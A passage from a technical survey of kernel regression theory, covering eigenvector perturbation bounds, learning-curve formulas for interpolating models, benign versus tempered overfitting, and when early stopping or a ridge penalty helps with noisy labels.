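With 1,000 photographs of cats and trucks, the eigenvalues in the first section's example are 450.2, 350.2 and 0.2, with 0.2 repeated 998 times. If $\|E\|$ is 10, each of the top two eigenvectors can turn by at most about 6 degrees. The tail eigenvectors can turn by any amount because there is no gap between their eigenvalues. Predictions that rely on them therefore depend on which inputs happen to be in the sample.

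Liu and colleagues bound the prediction error by a sum over eigenvectors, where each term is the label's component along the eigenvector multiplied by an estimate of the error in that eigenvector. The bound is small when the labels lie along top eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are large and well separated. This supports the general picture, but the bound is too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee. Even if $E$ is zero, a term of $2/(\lambda_i + \rho)$ remains for each eigenvector, where $\rho$ is the ridge strength. For the photographs with $\pm 1$ labels, this term alone adds about 3.3 to the bound at any sample size.

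The bound also becomes infinite when two top eigenvalues are equal, as in the two-group example, even though the predictions there are accurate. Rosasco and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the top eigenvectors as a block.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ridge penalty has little effect unless the labels lie along tail eigenvectors. Nearly all label noise lies along these eigenvectors, so the exception applies to noisy labels. However, their bound has no separate term for noise, and it becomes infinite when the noise has components along tail eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues.

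### Noise or alignment

| Result | Wrong training labels | Error measured against | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r/n$ argument | Independent, mean zero | Signal | Eigendirections do not depend on the noise |
| Li and colleagues | Any, up to $\Delta/8$ of each cluster | Clean labels | Very tight clusters, one clean label in each |
| Oymak and colleagues | Not separated from clean ones | Test labels with the same noise | Labels almost wholly in the top space |
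| Wang and Yang | Not separated from clean ones | Projection of the observed labels | Random split, small tail eigenvalues |
| Huang and colleagues | Uncorrelated, equal variance | Signal | Signal concentrated early in the order |
| Liu and colleagues | Not separated from clean ones | Labels of unseen data | Large, well-separated top eigenvalues |

Only the $r/n$ argument, the theorem of Li and colleagues and the minimax result of Huang and colleagues are about noise. The other three bounds are about alignment, and wrong labels affect them only by making the alignment worse.

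The results about noise cover different kinds of label errors. If an adversary chose the most damaging 20% of labels to corrupt in every cluster, the assumptions of the $r/n$ argument would fail, but Li and colleagues' theorem would still apply with two classes. Random flips at a rate of 40% exceed the theorem's cap of 25%, but they do little harm to a low-rank learner with enough data. In the two-group example with 10,000 inputs, such flips shrink the signal to 0.2, and the average of a group's 5,000 labels typically differs from that value by 0.014.

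## Exact formulas for the test error of a model that fits everything

In the two-group example, the norm bound for the interpolating model was vacuous, yet the model classified every new input correctly. For a fixed kernel, we can calculate the expected population error itself from the population eigenvalues of the kernel, the coefficients of the target function and the noise variance. The calculation shows that memorised noise does almost no harm with some kernels and ruins the predictions with others, depending mainly on the tail eigenvalues.

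### The learning-curve formula

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the formula for labels without noise. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, gave it a simpler form that includes noise. As before, $\lambda_i$ are the population eigenvalues, $\zeta_i$ the target's coefficients along the eigenfunctions, and $\rho$ the ridge strength, which is zero for interpolation. The first step is to find the positive number $\kappa$ that solves

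$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa} + \frac{\rho}{\kappa} = n.$$

This $\kappa$ has nothing to do with the scale of the starting weights, which had the same symbol earlier. It acts as a threshold on the eigenvalues. The learned fraction of each eigenfunction is

$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa},$$

which is close to 1 for eigenvalues far above $\kappa$ and close to 0 for those far below it. The expected squared error on new inputs with noisy labels is then

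$$E = \frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2}\left(\sum_i (1 - L_i)^2 \zeta_i^2 + \sigma^2\right).$$

The bracket contains the unlearned signal and the noise variance. The fraction in front is the overfitting factor, which is at least 1. Subtracting $\sigma^2$ from $E$ gives the population error against the signal.

Without a ridge penalty, the learned fractions add up to exactly $n$. Simon and colleagues prove a more general version of this rule that needs no assumption about the data. Suppose we train an interpolating model on each function in any complete orthonormal set, using the same $n$ training inputs each time. For each function, we average the product of the target and the learned function over all inputs. These averages sum to $n$ for any kernel, so the choice of kernel affects only how this total is divided among the functions. With a ridge penalty, the sum is less than $n$.

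The overfitting factor follows from the size of the random errors in the learned function. Its coefficient along eigenfunction $i$ has mean $L_i\zeta_i$ and variance $L_i^2 E/n$. Adding up the squared bias, the variance and the noise in the test labels gives

$$E = \sum_i (1-L_i)^2\zeta_i^2 + \frac{E}{n}\sum_i L_i^2 + \sigma^2,$$

and solving for $E$ gives the formula. The variance contains $E$ rather than $\sigma^2$ because, in a finite sample, the unlearned part of the function disturbs the other coefficients much as noise does. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, describe an equivalent problem in which a learner observes each coefficient directly, as in the model of Huang and colleagues, but with a noise variance of $E/n$ instead of $\sigma^2/n$.

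### Assumptions and proofs

Bordelon and colleagues derived the formula by calculating how the solution changes when one input is added to the training set. The exact change is a ratio of two random quantities, which they approximated by averaging the numerator and denominator separately. They then treated the number of training inputs $n$ as a continuous variable, which gave a differential equation they could solve. The replica method, a calculation from statistical physics, gave the same formula, but neither derivation is a proof.

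The derivation by Simon and colleagues assumes that replacing the eigenfunctions' values at a random input with independent normally distributed numbers does not change the error. Real eigenfunctions never have exactly this distribution; for instance, in the two-group example, a function that marks group membership takes only two values.

Proofs exist for narrower cases. According to Cheng and Montanari, earlier proofs required the number of features to be comparable to the number of examples and allowed a fixed additive error, which could exceed the quantity being predicted when that quantity was small. Their theorem covers any number of features, even infinitely many, and its error is a small percentage of the predicted value. The features must be independent with thin tails, or satisfy a related concentration condition, and the target must satisfy $f^* = T_k h$, the smoothness condition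 from the first section. For interpolation, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the sample must not be too close to zero.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, drop the smoothness condition and replace the requirement on the features with two weaker ones: the leading eigenfunctions must not vary too much from input to input, and the tail's contribution to the kernel matrix must be close to a multiple of the identity matrix. They verify both for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs. In this setting, the formula's relative error is at most of order $d^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. For $d = 24$ that is 0.45 before constants, which is a weak guarantee, but the formula closely matched their simulations in 24 dimensions, with noisy labels and interpolating models, from very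 small samples up to 20,000 examples.

The formula also predicted the test error of three interpolating kernels on MNIST digits. Misiakiewicz and Saeed estimated the eigenvalues and target coefficients from 25,000 images. The experiment used the original labels, so it supports the part of the formula about unlearned signal more than the part about noise. The formula does not hold for every kernel, because some kernels have a test error that never settles near a fixed value, however large the sample.

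### The two-group example

In the two-group example, each group contains half of all inputs and the similarity within a group is 0.8, so the top two population eigenvalues are each $0.8/2 = 0.4$. The eigenvalues sum to the average similarity of an input with itself, which is 1, so the tail eigenvalues sum to 0.2.

So far every input has had a private feature that no other input shares. In the formula this corresponds to endless tail directions with vanishingly small eigenvalues. With 100 examples and no ridge, the equation for the threshold is

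$$\frac{0.8}{0.4 + \kappa} + \frac{0.2}{\kappa} = 100,$$

so $\kappa = 0.00204$. The model learns 99.5% of each top eigenfunction, which takes up 1.99 units of the budget. The other 98.01 units are spread so thinly over the tail that their squares add nothing to $\sum L_i^2$. The overfitting factor is $100/98.02 = 1.020$. With 20% flipped labels, so that $\sigma^2 = 0.64$, interpolation adds 0.0129 to the squared error.

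We can check the formula directly. The prediction for a new input is 0.995 times the average label of the 50 training inputs in its group. That average has the variance of 0.0128 found earlier, and the error against the signal is 0.0127. The formula is within 2% of this value, although the group features are far from normally distributed.

If the tail instead has 200 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 0.001, the eigenvalues still add up to 0.2. The similarities between inputs barely change, from 0.8 to 0.8 plus or minus about 0.014. The threshold falls to 0.00104, and the model learns 49% of each tail direction. The squares of the learned fractions add up to 50, which makes the overfitting factor 2.00. Interpolation adds 0.64 to the squared error, fifty times as much as before.

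| Tail directions | Eigenvalue of each | Learned fraction of each | Added squared error | New inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 98% | 32 | 46% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 49% | 0.640 | 23% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 4.9% | 0.047 | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | 0.5% | 0.016 | under 0.001% |
| Endless | near 0 | near 0 | 0.013 | under 0.001% |

The misclassification rates come from the mean and variance of the learned coefficients. With 200 tail directions, the prediction for a new input from the group labelled $+1$ has mean 0.598 and standard deviation 0.80. If the prediction is roughly normally distributed, it is negative, and therefore wrong, about 23% of the time.

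This damage comes from small chance similarities between a new input and the training inputs. To fit the wrong labels, the model multiplies the similarity to each training input by a weight that is typically about 4 in size. With private features, these weights have almost no effect on a new input. With 200 shared directions, a new input has a chance similarity of about 0.014 with each of the 100 training inputs, and the sum of the 100 weighted similarities has a variance of about 0.32. The actual variance is twice that, because in a sample of 100 the tail eigenvalues of the kernel matrix range from about 0.02 to 0.58 instead of all being 0.2, and fitting noise along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues takes much larger weights.

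With 100 tail directions there are barely more directions than examples, so the model has to learn each direction almost completely. The test error rises to a very high value, called the double-descent peak. Simon and colleagues trace the peak to a sharp drop in the eigenvalues near position $n$, which makes the kernel use all its learning capacity on the first $n$ directions.

### Estimating the error from noisy data

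The formula assumes knowledge of the target, which nobody has in practice. Yet the same theory yields an estimate from the training set alone. With a positive ridge, the training error against the noisy labels equals $E$ multiplied by $(\rho/n\kappa)^2$, a result that Simon and colleagues take from *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020). The threshold can be estimated from the kernel matrix, because $1/\kappa$ is approximately the trace of $(K+\rho I)^{-1}$. Together these give

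$$E \approx \frac{n\, \tilde y^\top (K + \rho I)^{-2}\, \tilde y}{\big(\operatorname{tr}\,(K+\rho I)^{-1}\big)^2}.$$

Statisticians have used this estimate since the 1970s under the name generalised cross-validation. Under the assumptions of their main theorem, Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that it is accurate for all ridge strengths from zero up to a chosen maximum. It still works for an interpolating model, whose training error is zero and therefore uninformative.

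In the two-group example with private features, the trace of $K^{-1}$ is 490.05, which matches $1/\kappa$ to two decimal places. Averaged over random flips, the estimate is 0.653, the same value the formula gives. Most of that error comes from noise in the test labels, so finding the error against the signal requires a separate estimate of $\sigma^2$.

### Effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, identified which eigenvalues make interpolation harmless without computing the exact error. Benign overfitting means that a model interpolates noisy labels while its population error stays close to the best achievable. They studied linear regression with independent, thin-tailed features, which includes kernel regression if the eigenfunctions behave this way. Their result uses two measures of how many directions the tail after position $k$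 effectively contains:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the tail has $p$ equal eigenvalues, both effective ranks are $p$. If one eigenvalue dominates the tail, both are close to 1.

Let $k^*$ be the first position at which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. When $k^*$ is well below $n$, the error that interpolated noise adds is, up to constant factors,

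$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The first term is the $r/n$ share of the noise that any method picks up by fitting the top directions. The second is the error added by fitting the remaining noise using the tail directions. It is small if the tail has many more effective directions than there are examples.

In the two-group example, $k^* = 2$ and $R_2$ is the number of tail directions. With 2,000 tail directions, the expression is $0.64 \times (0.02 + 0.05) = 0.045$, close to the 0.047 in the table. With 200, it is 0.33, about half the exact value. The expression is accurate only up to unspecified constants, so it can be off by this much.

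The total population error vanishes as $n$ grows only if three ratios go to zero: $k^*/n$, $n/R_{k^*}$ and $r_0/n$. The condition on $r_0$ ensures that the model learns the signal, and it requires the sum of the eigenvalues to be small relative to $n$ times the largest one. The tail of the eigenvalues must be long and flat so that fitting the noise adds little to the error, but its sum must stay small.

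Very few fixed, infinite sequences of eigenvalues satisfy all three conditions. Among eigenvalues of the form $i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$, only those with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$ do, and these shrink just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The conditions are much easier to satisfy if the number of directions grows with the sample size. Bartlett and colleagues take eigenvalues that shrink exponentially and add the same small amount to each of $p$ directions. Overfitting is then benign exactly when $p$ grows faster than $n$ and the total added is of smaller order than $n$ but not exponentially small. The two-group kernel with private features has the same structure, with an added total of 0.2.

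### The cost of overfitting

An interpolating model may have a high population error because the target is hard for its kernel at any ridge strength, not because it interpolates. To separate these causes, Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, define the cost of overfitting as the interpolating model's error divided by that of the best-tuned ridge model, with both errors measured on noisy test labels. Assuming the learning-curve formula holds, they prove that this cost never exceeds the overfitting factor at zero ridge.

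The proof is short. A ridge penalty raises $\kappa$, so a ridge model leaves at least as much signal unlearned as the interpolating model does, and the ridge model's overfitting factor is at least 1. The error of the best ridge model is therefore at least the interpolating model's unlearned signal plus $\sigma^2$. The error of the interpolating model is that same sum times its own overfitting factor.

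This bound depends on the kernel and the inputs but not on the target. It is also the best possible bound of that kind, because labels that are pure noise reach it. A simpler version uses the effective rank: for any $k < n$ with $R_k > n$, the factor is at most

$$\frac{n^2}{(n-k)^2}\cdot\frac{R_k}{R_k - n}.$$

With 2,000 tail directions in the two-group example and $k=2$, this is 1.10, and the exact factor is 1.07.

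With 200 tail directions, the best ridge strength is about 3. It reduces the error on noisy labels from 1.280 to 0.654, so the cost of overfitting is 1.96, just under the bound of 2.00. This ratio understates the harm from interpolating because both errors include the 0.64 of noise in the test labels. Measured against the signal, the interpolating model's error is 0.640, about 44 times the ridge model's 0.014. With private features, the cost of overfitting is 1.0005, and the interpolating model's error against the signal is only 3% higher than that of the best ridge model.

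### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the limit of their error as the number of examples grows while the input distribution stays the same. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best achievable, which is $\sigma^2$ on noisy test labels. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit, or reaches chance level in classification. Anything in between is tempered. For interpolating kernel regression, the limit depends on how fast the eigenvalues shrink:

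| Eigenvalues | Limit of $k/r_k$ | Limit of the error on noisy labels | Type | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i^{-1}\log^{-\alpha} i$, with $\alpha > 1$ | 0 | $\sigma^2$ | Benign | No well-known kernel in a fixed dimension |
| $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$ | $\alpha - 1$ | $\alpha\sigma^2$ | Tempered | Laplace kernel, NTK of ReLU networks |
| Faster than any power, such as $e^{-i}$ | Infinite | Infinite | Catastrophic | Gaussian kernel |

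Mallinar and colleagues used the formula to prove that representative sequences of each type have these limits, and conjectured that the pattern holds in general. Zhou and colleagues then showed that the limit of $k/r_k$ determines the type for any fixed infinite sequence of eigenvalues for which that limit exists.

The result for power laws has a short derivation. If $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$, then $L_i = 1/(1+\kappa i^\alpha)$, which falls at the rate $\alpha L_i(1-L_i)/i$ as $i$ increases. For large $n$ we can treat the sums as integrals, and integration by parts gives

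$$\sum_i L_i \approx \alpha \sum_i L_i(1 - L_i).$$

The left side is $n$, so $\sum L_i^2$ is about $(1 - 1/\alpha)\,n$ and the overfitting factor is $\alpha$. The unlearned signal vanishes in the limit, so only the noise contributes to the error. In simulations with normally distributed features and 1,024 examples, the error closely followed $\alpha\sigma^2$.

For inputs that fill $d$ dimensions, the $i$-th eigenvalue of the Laplace kernel, and of the NTK of ReLU networks, shrinks as $i^{-(d+1)/d}$. The formula therefore predicts that interpolation adds $\sigma^2/d$ to the error, however much data there is. With 20% of labels flipped, the added error is 0.064 in ten dimensions and 0.0064 in a hundred.

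In one dimension the formula overestimates the variance that label noise adds to a prediction. With enough data, an interpolating Laplace kernel joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. A new input falls at a random fraction $t$ of the way between two neighbours, so the noise in its prediction has variance $\sigma^2$ times the average of $(1-t)^2 + t^2$, which is $2/3$. The formula gives $\sigma^2$, which is 50% too high. It treats the eigenfunctions as independent random numbers, but in one dimension they are smooth waves that depend on one another. Overfitting is still tempered, but the constant is wrong. Mallinar and colleagues say that the independence assumption needs checking for each kernel.

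The catastrophic limit for the Gaussian kernel can be irrelevant at realistic sample sizes. The kernel's eigenvalues shrink roughly as $e^{-i^{2/d}}$, which is very slow at first when the input dimension $d$ is large. When Mallinar and colleagues trained interpolating Gaussian kernels on pure noise, raising $d$ lowered the error at a given sample size and increased the number of examples at which the error began to diverge. This may explain why Belkin and colleagues' Gaussian-kernel classifiers, trained on data with 50 coordinates, interpolated noisy labels with almost no loss of accuracy despite this limit.

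A fixed positive ridge makes all of these kernels benign in the limit, provided that the kernel can represent the target.

### Smooth kernels in a fixed dimension

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove that overfitting is not benign in a fixed dimension for common kernels, without assuming that the eigenfunctions act like random numbers. Earlier proofs by other researchers covered only exact interpolation. Theirs covers every function that meets two conditions:

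- its training error against the noisy labels is below $\sigma^2$ by at least a fixed fraction;
- its norm is at most a constant times that of the smallest-norm interpolating function.

With probability approaching 1, the population error of every such function stays above a positive constant times $\sigma^2$. The theorem assumes a smooth target and normally distributed noise, and it applies to a family of kernels that includes the Laplace kernel in three or more dimensions. A similar theorem covers the NTK of ReLU networks of any depth, for inputs on part of a sphere.

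The proof uses the fact that a function with limited norm cannot change too sharply between inputs. A function that fits a good part of the noise must be far from the target at a fixed share of the training inputs. It cannot return to the target immediately, so its predictions are also poor in a region around each of these inputs that holds about $1/n$ of the probability. The number of these regions is proportional to $n$, so together they cover a fixed share of all inputs.

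Ridge regression at any strength and gradient flow stopped at any time meet the norm condition. The theorem therefore also applies to models that do not fully interpolate the data but have fitted a fixed share of the noise. It does not give the size of the constant or its dependence on the dimension, so it does not confirm the $\sigma^2/d$ prediction.

Haas and colleagues also show that adding a narrow spike to a smooth kernel can avoid this result. The spike gives each input extra similarity only to itself and its closest neighbours. If it narrows in the right way as $n$ grows, the interpolating model is benign even in a low dimension. The private features in the two-group example are the extreme case, where the smooth part of the kernel is 0.8 or 0 and the spike has height 0.2 and zero width.

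For a wide network, the equivalent change is to add a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU activation. Two-layer networks with this activation fitted noisy low-dimensional data almost completely and still predicted well. This shows that benign overfitting is possible in a few dimensions, but standard ReLU networks do not have such a spike in their kernel, so it does not show that ordinary networks achieve it.

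### Large dimensions and gradient descent

High-dimensional inputs can produce a long, flat tail of eigenvalues without any spike. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and a kernel that depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are polynomials. For each degree $q$, there are about $d^q/q!$ eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue of order $d^{-q}$. Bordelon and colleagues found that a sample of order $d^q$ is enough to learn all degrees below $q$, while degree $q$ is only partly learned and higher degrees are not yet learned.

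Overfitting is nearly benign when the number of examples lies well between the sizes of two blocks. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 30,000 examples, the top directions are the 1,001 constant and linear functions, and the quadratic block adds about 500,000 directions to the tail. By the bound of Zhou and colleagues, overfitting then raises the test error by at most 14%, whatever the target. The bound no longer guarantees a small increase as the sample grows towards 500,000 examples, the size of the quadratic block, where Misiakiewicz and Saeed note that the error can peak again.

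If $n$ grows as $d^\gamma$, the noise that interpolation adds is of order $d^{q}/n + n/d^{q+1}$, where $q$ is the whole part of $\gamma$. This is smallest when $\gamma$ is halfway between two whole numbers, where it is of order $d^{-1/2}$, or about 0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$. Interpolation can match the best method up to a constant factor if the target is rough, because the best method then also has a fairly high error. If the target is smooth, the best method can do much better than interpolation.

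*Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* extends this analysis from ridge regression to gradient flow and other spectral filters. For each method, it gives the order of the population error at every level of regularisation, down to interpolation. Interpolation reaches the best possible order for targets up to a smoothness threshold that depends on $\gamma$, a result the paper credits to earlier work from 2025.

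It also compares each method with a simpler one that applies the same filter to the population eigenvalues, with regularisation of at least order $1/n$. The tail of the kernel therefore acts like a small ridge even without a penalty. In the two-group example with private features, $n\kappa$ acts as the ridge strength and equals 0.204, close to the 0.2 that the private features add to the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

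These results for gradient flow give the error's order of magnitude but not the constants in the learning-curve formula, so they cannot distinguish a method that doubles the error from one that leaves it unchanged. The proofs also require inputs spread evenly over a sphere. An extension to other input distributions covers only ridge regression when $\gamma$ is not a whole number.

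## Exact results on when early stopping helps

Even when overfitting is benign, the model might have predicted better earlier in training. Its error on the training inputs, measured against the clean labels, always rises before interpolation, but its population error need not. To find the best time to stop, we need to know the population error throughout training, accurately enough to detect differences of a percentage point or less.

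### Three stages of kernel learning

Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, followed gradient flow for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs. The labels are the target plus Gaussian noise. They compared the trained model with an oracle, which is the model that the same training would produce with unlimited data. If the number of examples $n$ lies well between $d^q$ and $d^{q+1}$ for a whole number $q$, training passes through three stages:

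| Training time | Error on the training set | Error on new inputs | Oracle's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below $n$ | Same as the oracle's | Same as the oracle's | Falls in steps, one polynomial degree at a time |
| From about $n$ to $d^{q+1}$ | Falls to zero | Same as the oracle's | Constant |
| Well above $d^{q+1}$ | Zero | Constant | Falls again as the oracle learns higher degrees |

All errors in the table are measured against noisy labels. For example, with $d = 400$ and $n = 8{,}000$, both models learn the linear part of the target once the time is well past 400. Training fits the noise at times around 8,000, and the oracle starts to learn the quadratic part at times around 160,000.

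Between times of about 8,000 and 160,000, the model has fitted every noisy label and its error on new inputs has not changed, so stopping early would make no difference. But the theorem holds only up to differences that vanish as $d$ grows. With 8,000 examples and about 80,000 quadratic functions in the tail, the fitted noise could still add about a tenth of the noise variance to the error, according to the effective-rank formula.

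The theorem also excludes sample sizes close to an integer power of $d$. At these sizes the middle stage disappears, because the model learns part of the target while it fits the noise. The stopping time can matter most in these cases, the simplest of which is a sample size proportional to $d$.

Ghosh and colleagues also show that a kernel can generalise better while fitting its training data more slowly. If cyclically shifting an input's coordinates never changes the target, a kernel with the same symmetry predicts as well as an ordinary one trained on $d$ times as many examples, but it takes about $d$ times as long to interpolate.

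### A rule mixed with random labels

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) introduced a model in which the sample size is proportional to the dimension. Each input $x$ is a random vector with $d$ coordinates. A hidden vector $w$ gives it the score $g(x) = \langle w, x\rangle/\sqrt d$, which has variance 1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the label follows the rule and is the sign of the score. With probability $\varepsilon$, it is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Farné and colleagues call the random labels facts. Their example is a language model that has to learn how regular verbs form the past tense and memorise the irregular ones.

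For the learner, these facts are ordinary label noise. Half of the random labels match the rule by chance, so randomly labelling a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples is equivalent to symmetric label flips at rate $\varepsilon/2$. The population error is the fraction of new inputs on which the model's prediction and the score have opposite signs.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated this error at every moment of gradient flow. They started from image-classification experiments in which large networks did not get worse after fitting random labels.

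### Two numbers that describe a kernel

The theory covers kernels of the form $k(x, x') = h(z)$, where $z = \langle x, x'\rangle/d$ and $h$ is smooth near zero. Each input has length $\sqrt d$, so $z$ is 1 for an input with itself. For two different random inputs it is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$, and its square is only 0.001. Between different inputs, the kernel is therefore nearly a straight line in $z$, and the curved part of $h$ matters only on the diagonal of the kernel matrix:

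$$K \approx \text{constant} + \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_*^2\, I, \qquad \mu_1^2 = h'(0), \quad \mu_*^2 = h(1) - h(0) - h'(0).$$

Here $C$ is the table of the $z$ values. The constant does not affect the errors because the two classes are equally common. The linear part, with strength $\mu_1$, can learn the rule. The remainder, with strength $\mu_*$, acts like the private features in the two-group example.

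Let $s$ be an eigenvalue of $C$, and let $b = \mu_*^2/\mu_1^2$. The corresponding eigenvalue of $K$ is $\mu_1^2(s+b)$. If the model starts from zero, gradient flow has fitted the fraction $1 - e^{-\tau(s+b)}$ of the noisy labels along this direction at time $\tau$, measured in units of $1/\mu_1^2$. A share $s/(s+b)$ of the fit comes from the linear part and carries over to new inputs. The rest comes from the private part and does not. The filter that determines predictions on new inputs is therefore

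$$F_\tau(s) = \frac{s\,\big(1 - e^{-\tau(s+b)}\big)}{s+b}.$$

At the end of training, the model fits the training labels completely, but the filter for new inputs is only $s/(s+b)$. Ridge regression with strength $b$ on a purely linear kernel has the same filter.

### The critical kernel

The best filter follows from the amounts of signal and noise in the labels. Split each label into $a\,g(x)$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score, where

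$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

The remainder has variance $1 - a^2$. With 10% random labels, $a^2$ is 0.516, so the variance is 0.484. Without random labels it would still be 0.363, because a label records only the sign of the score.

Along a direction with eigenvalue $s$, the expected squared signal is $a^2 s$ and the noise variance is $1 - a^2$. The earlier formula for the best fraction to fit, signal divided by signal plus noise, gives

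$$\frac{a^2 s}{a^2 s + 1 - a^2} = \frac{s}{s + b_c}, \qquad b_c = \frac{1-a^2}{a^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

An interpolating kernel has exactly this filter if $b = b_c$, that is, if the ratio $\mu_1/\mu_*$ equals

$$c(\varepsilon) = \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that no kernel in this family has a lower population error at any stopping time. The proof bounds the correlation between the model's prediction and the score. Only this correlation matters for classification, so any constant multiple of the best filter would do equally well.

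They describe a kernel by its angle, $\arctan(\mu_1/\mu_*)$, which is large when the linear part dominates. The critical angle is the one whose tangent is $c(\varepsilon)$. There are three cases:

- **Angle above the critical one ($b < b_c$).** The kernel has too little private similarity, so the interpolating model fits too much noise through its linear part. The population error falls, reaches a minimum at a finite time and then rises.
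- **Angle below the critical one ($b > b_c$).** The population error falls until interpolation, so early stopping never helps. However, the private part takes up too much of the signal, and the final error is higher than that of the critical kernel.
- **Critical angle.** The error falls until interpolation and ends at the lowest value that any kernel in the family reaches at any time.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $b_c$ is 0.939 and $c(\varepsilon)$ is 1.032, so the critical angle is about $0.255\pi$, or 46 degrees. The critical angle falls as the noise increases, because a noisier problem calls for a larger private part. We can also fix the kernel and solve for the noise level at which its angle becomes critical:

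$$\varepsilon_c = 1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sin(\text{angle}).$$

For an angle of $\pi/5$ (36 degrees), stopping early with this kernel helps only if more than 26.3% of the labels are random, which means that more than about 13% are wrong.

The same formulas apply to familiar kernels. The table gives the errors for 10% random labels and 1.5 training examples per coordinate.

| Kernel | $b$ | Early stopping helps if | Error at interpolation | Error with the best ridge |
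|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide two-layer network, smooth step-shaped (erf) units, only the output layer trained | 0.09 | Always | 27.0% | 24.6% |
| Same with ReLU units | 0.36 | Always | 25.1% | 24.6% |
| Wide two-layer ReLU network, only the hidden layer trained | 1.00 | More than 11% of labels are random | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Gaussian kernel, $h(z) = e^{-4(1-z)}$ | 12.4 | More than 66% of labels are random | 26.3% | 26.3% |

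Arora and colleagues' theorem uses the kernel for the trained hidden layer, which is almost critical at this noise level. The narrow Gaussian kernel gains nothing from early stopping, but it still does worse than the ReLU kernels.

### Why the amount of data does not move the boundary

The number of examples per coordinate, $n/d$, determines which eigenvalues $s$ occur. With 1.5 examples per coordinate, the positive eigenvalues of $C$ range from 0.05 to 4.95, and with more data they are larger. The best filter is $s/(s+b_c)$ for every $s$, and $b_c$ depends only on the noise, so comparing $b$ with $b_c$ gives the same result whichever eigenvalues occur.

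The proof follows the directions that training fits last, which are those with the smallest $s$. Each direction adds to the variance of the predictions on new inputs and to their agreement with the rule. Late in training, the variance per unit of agreement is proportional to

$$\frac{s + b_c}{s + b}.$$

If $b < b_c$, this ratio is largest for small $s$. The directions fitted last then add more variance, relative to their signal, than the model has on average, so the error rises as they are fitted. If $b > b_c$, the ratio is smallest for small $s$, so fitting these directions keeps reducing the error. If $b = b_c$, the ratio is the same in every direction, and the error still falls until the end of training because the slow directions are underfitted before then.

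The size of the random starting weights also does not affect the boundary, but it does affect the timing. With large starting weights, the model can memorise the random labels well before it has finished learning the rule. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked the curves in simulations with a full Gaussian kernel, without the linear approximation, in 1,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The errors matched the theory in all four settings they tried, including one with this delay.

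### How much early stopping gains

Even when the best stopping time is finite, stopping then may be only slightly more accurate than training to interpolation. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová map the gain for the kernel with angle $\pi/5$ over a range of noise levels and sample sizes. Below 26.3% random labels, the gain is exactly zero. Above that level, the contours on their map mark gains of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points, so stopping at the best time would correctly classify at most a few more inputs per thousand.

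The gain from early stopping is small because the kernel's private part already acts as a ridge of strength 1.89. The gain is larger for kernels closer to linear. In the setting of the table, when training starts from zero, the error at the best stopping time is nearly the same for all kernels above the critical angle. Early stopping therefore reduces the error by more than two percentage points for the erf kernel, but by only about half a point for the ReLU kernel in the second row.

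The best stopping time in these results is the one that minimises the population error. In practice we would have to estimate it from validation data, and an estimation error could easily outweigh a gain of 0.4 points.

### Why the best ridge beats the best stopping time

With a ridge penalty of strength $\rho$, the final filter for new inputs becomes $s/(s + b + \rho/\mu_1^2)$. A kernel with too small a private part can therefore make up the difference exactly. Farné and colleagues found the best ridge strength to be

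$$\rho = \mu_1^2\, b_c - \mu_*^2$$

whenever this is positive, and zero otherwise. For the ReLU kernel in the second row of the table, with 10% random labels, it is 0.144. Every kernel above the critical angle then reaches the same lowest error.

Early stopping cannot match the best filter, even up to a constant factor, at any finite time. That would require $(s+b_c)(1 - e^{-\tau(s+b)})$ to be proportional to $s + b$ over the whole range of eigenvalues, but the exponential makes the first expression nonlinear in $s$. Compared with the best ridge, early stopping fits directions with small eigenvalues too little and those with large eigenvalues too much.

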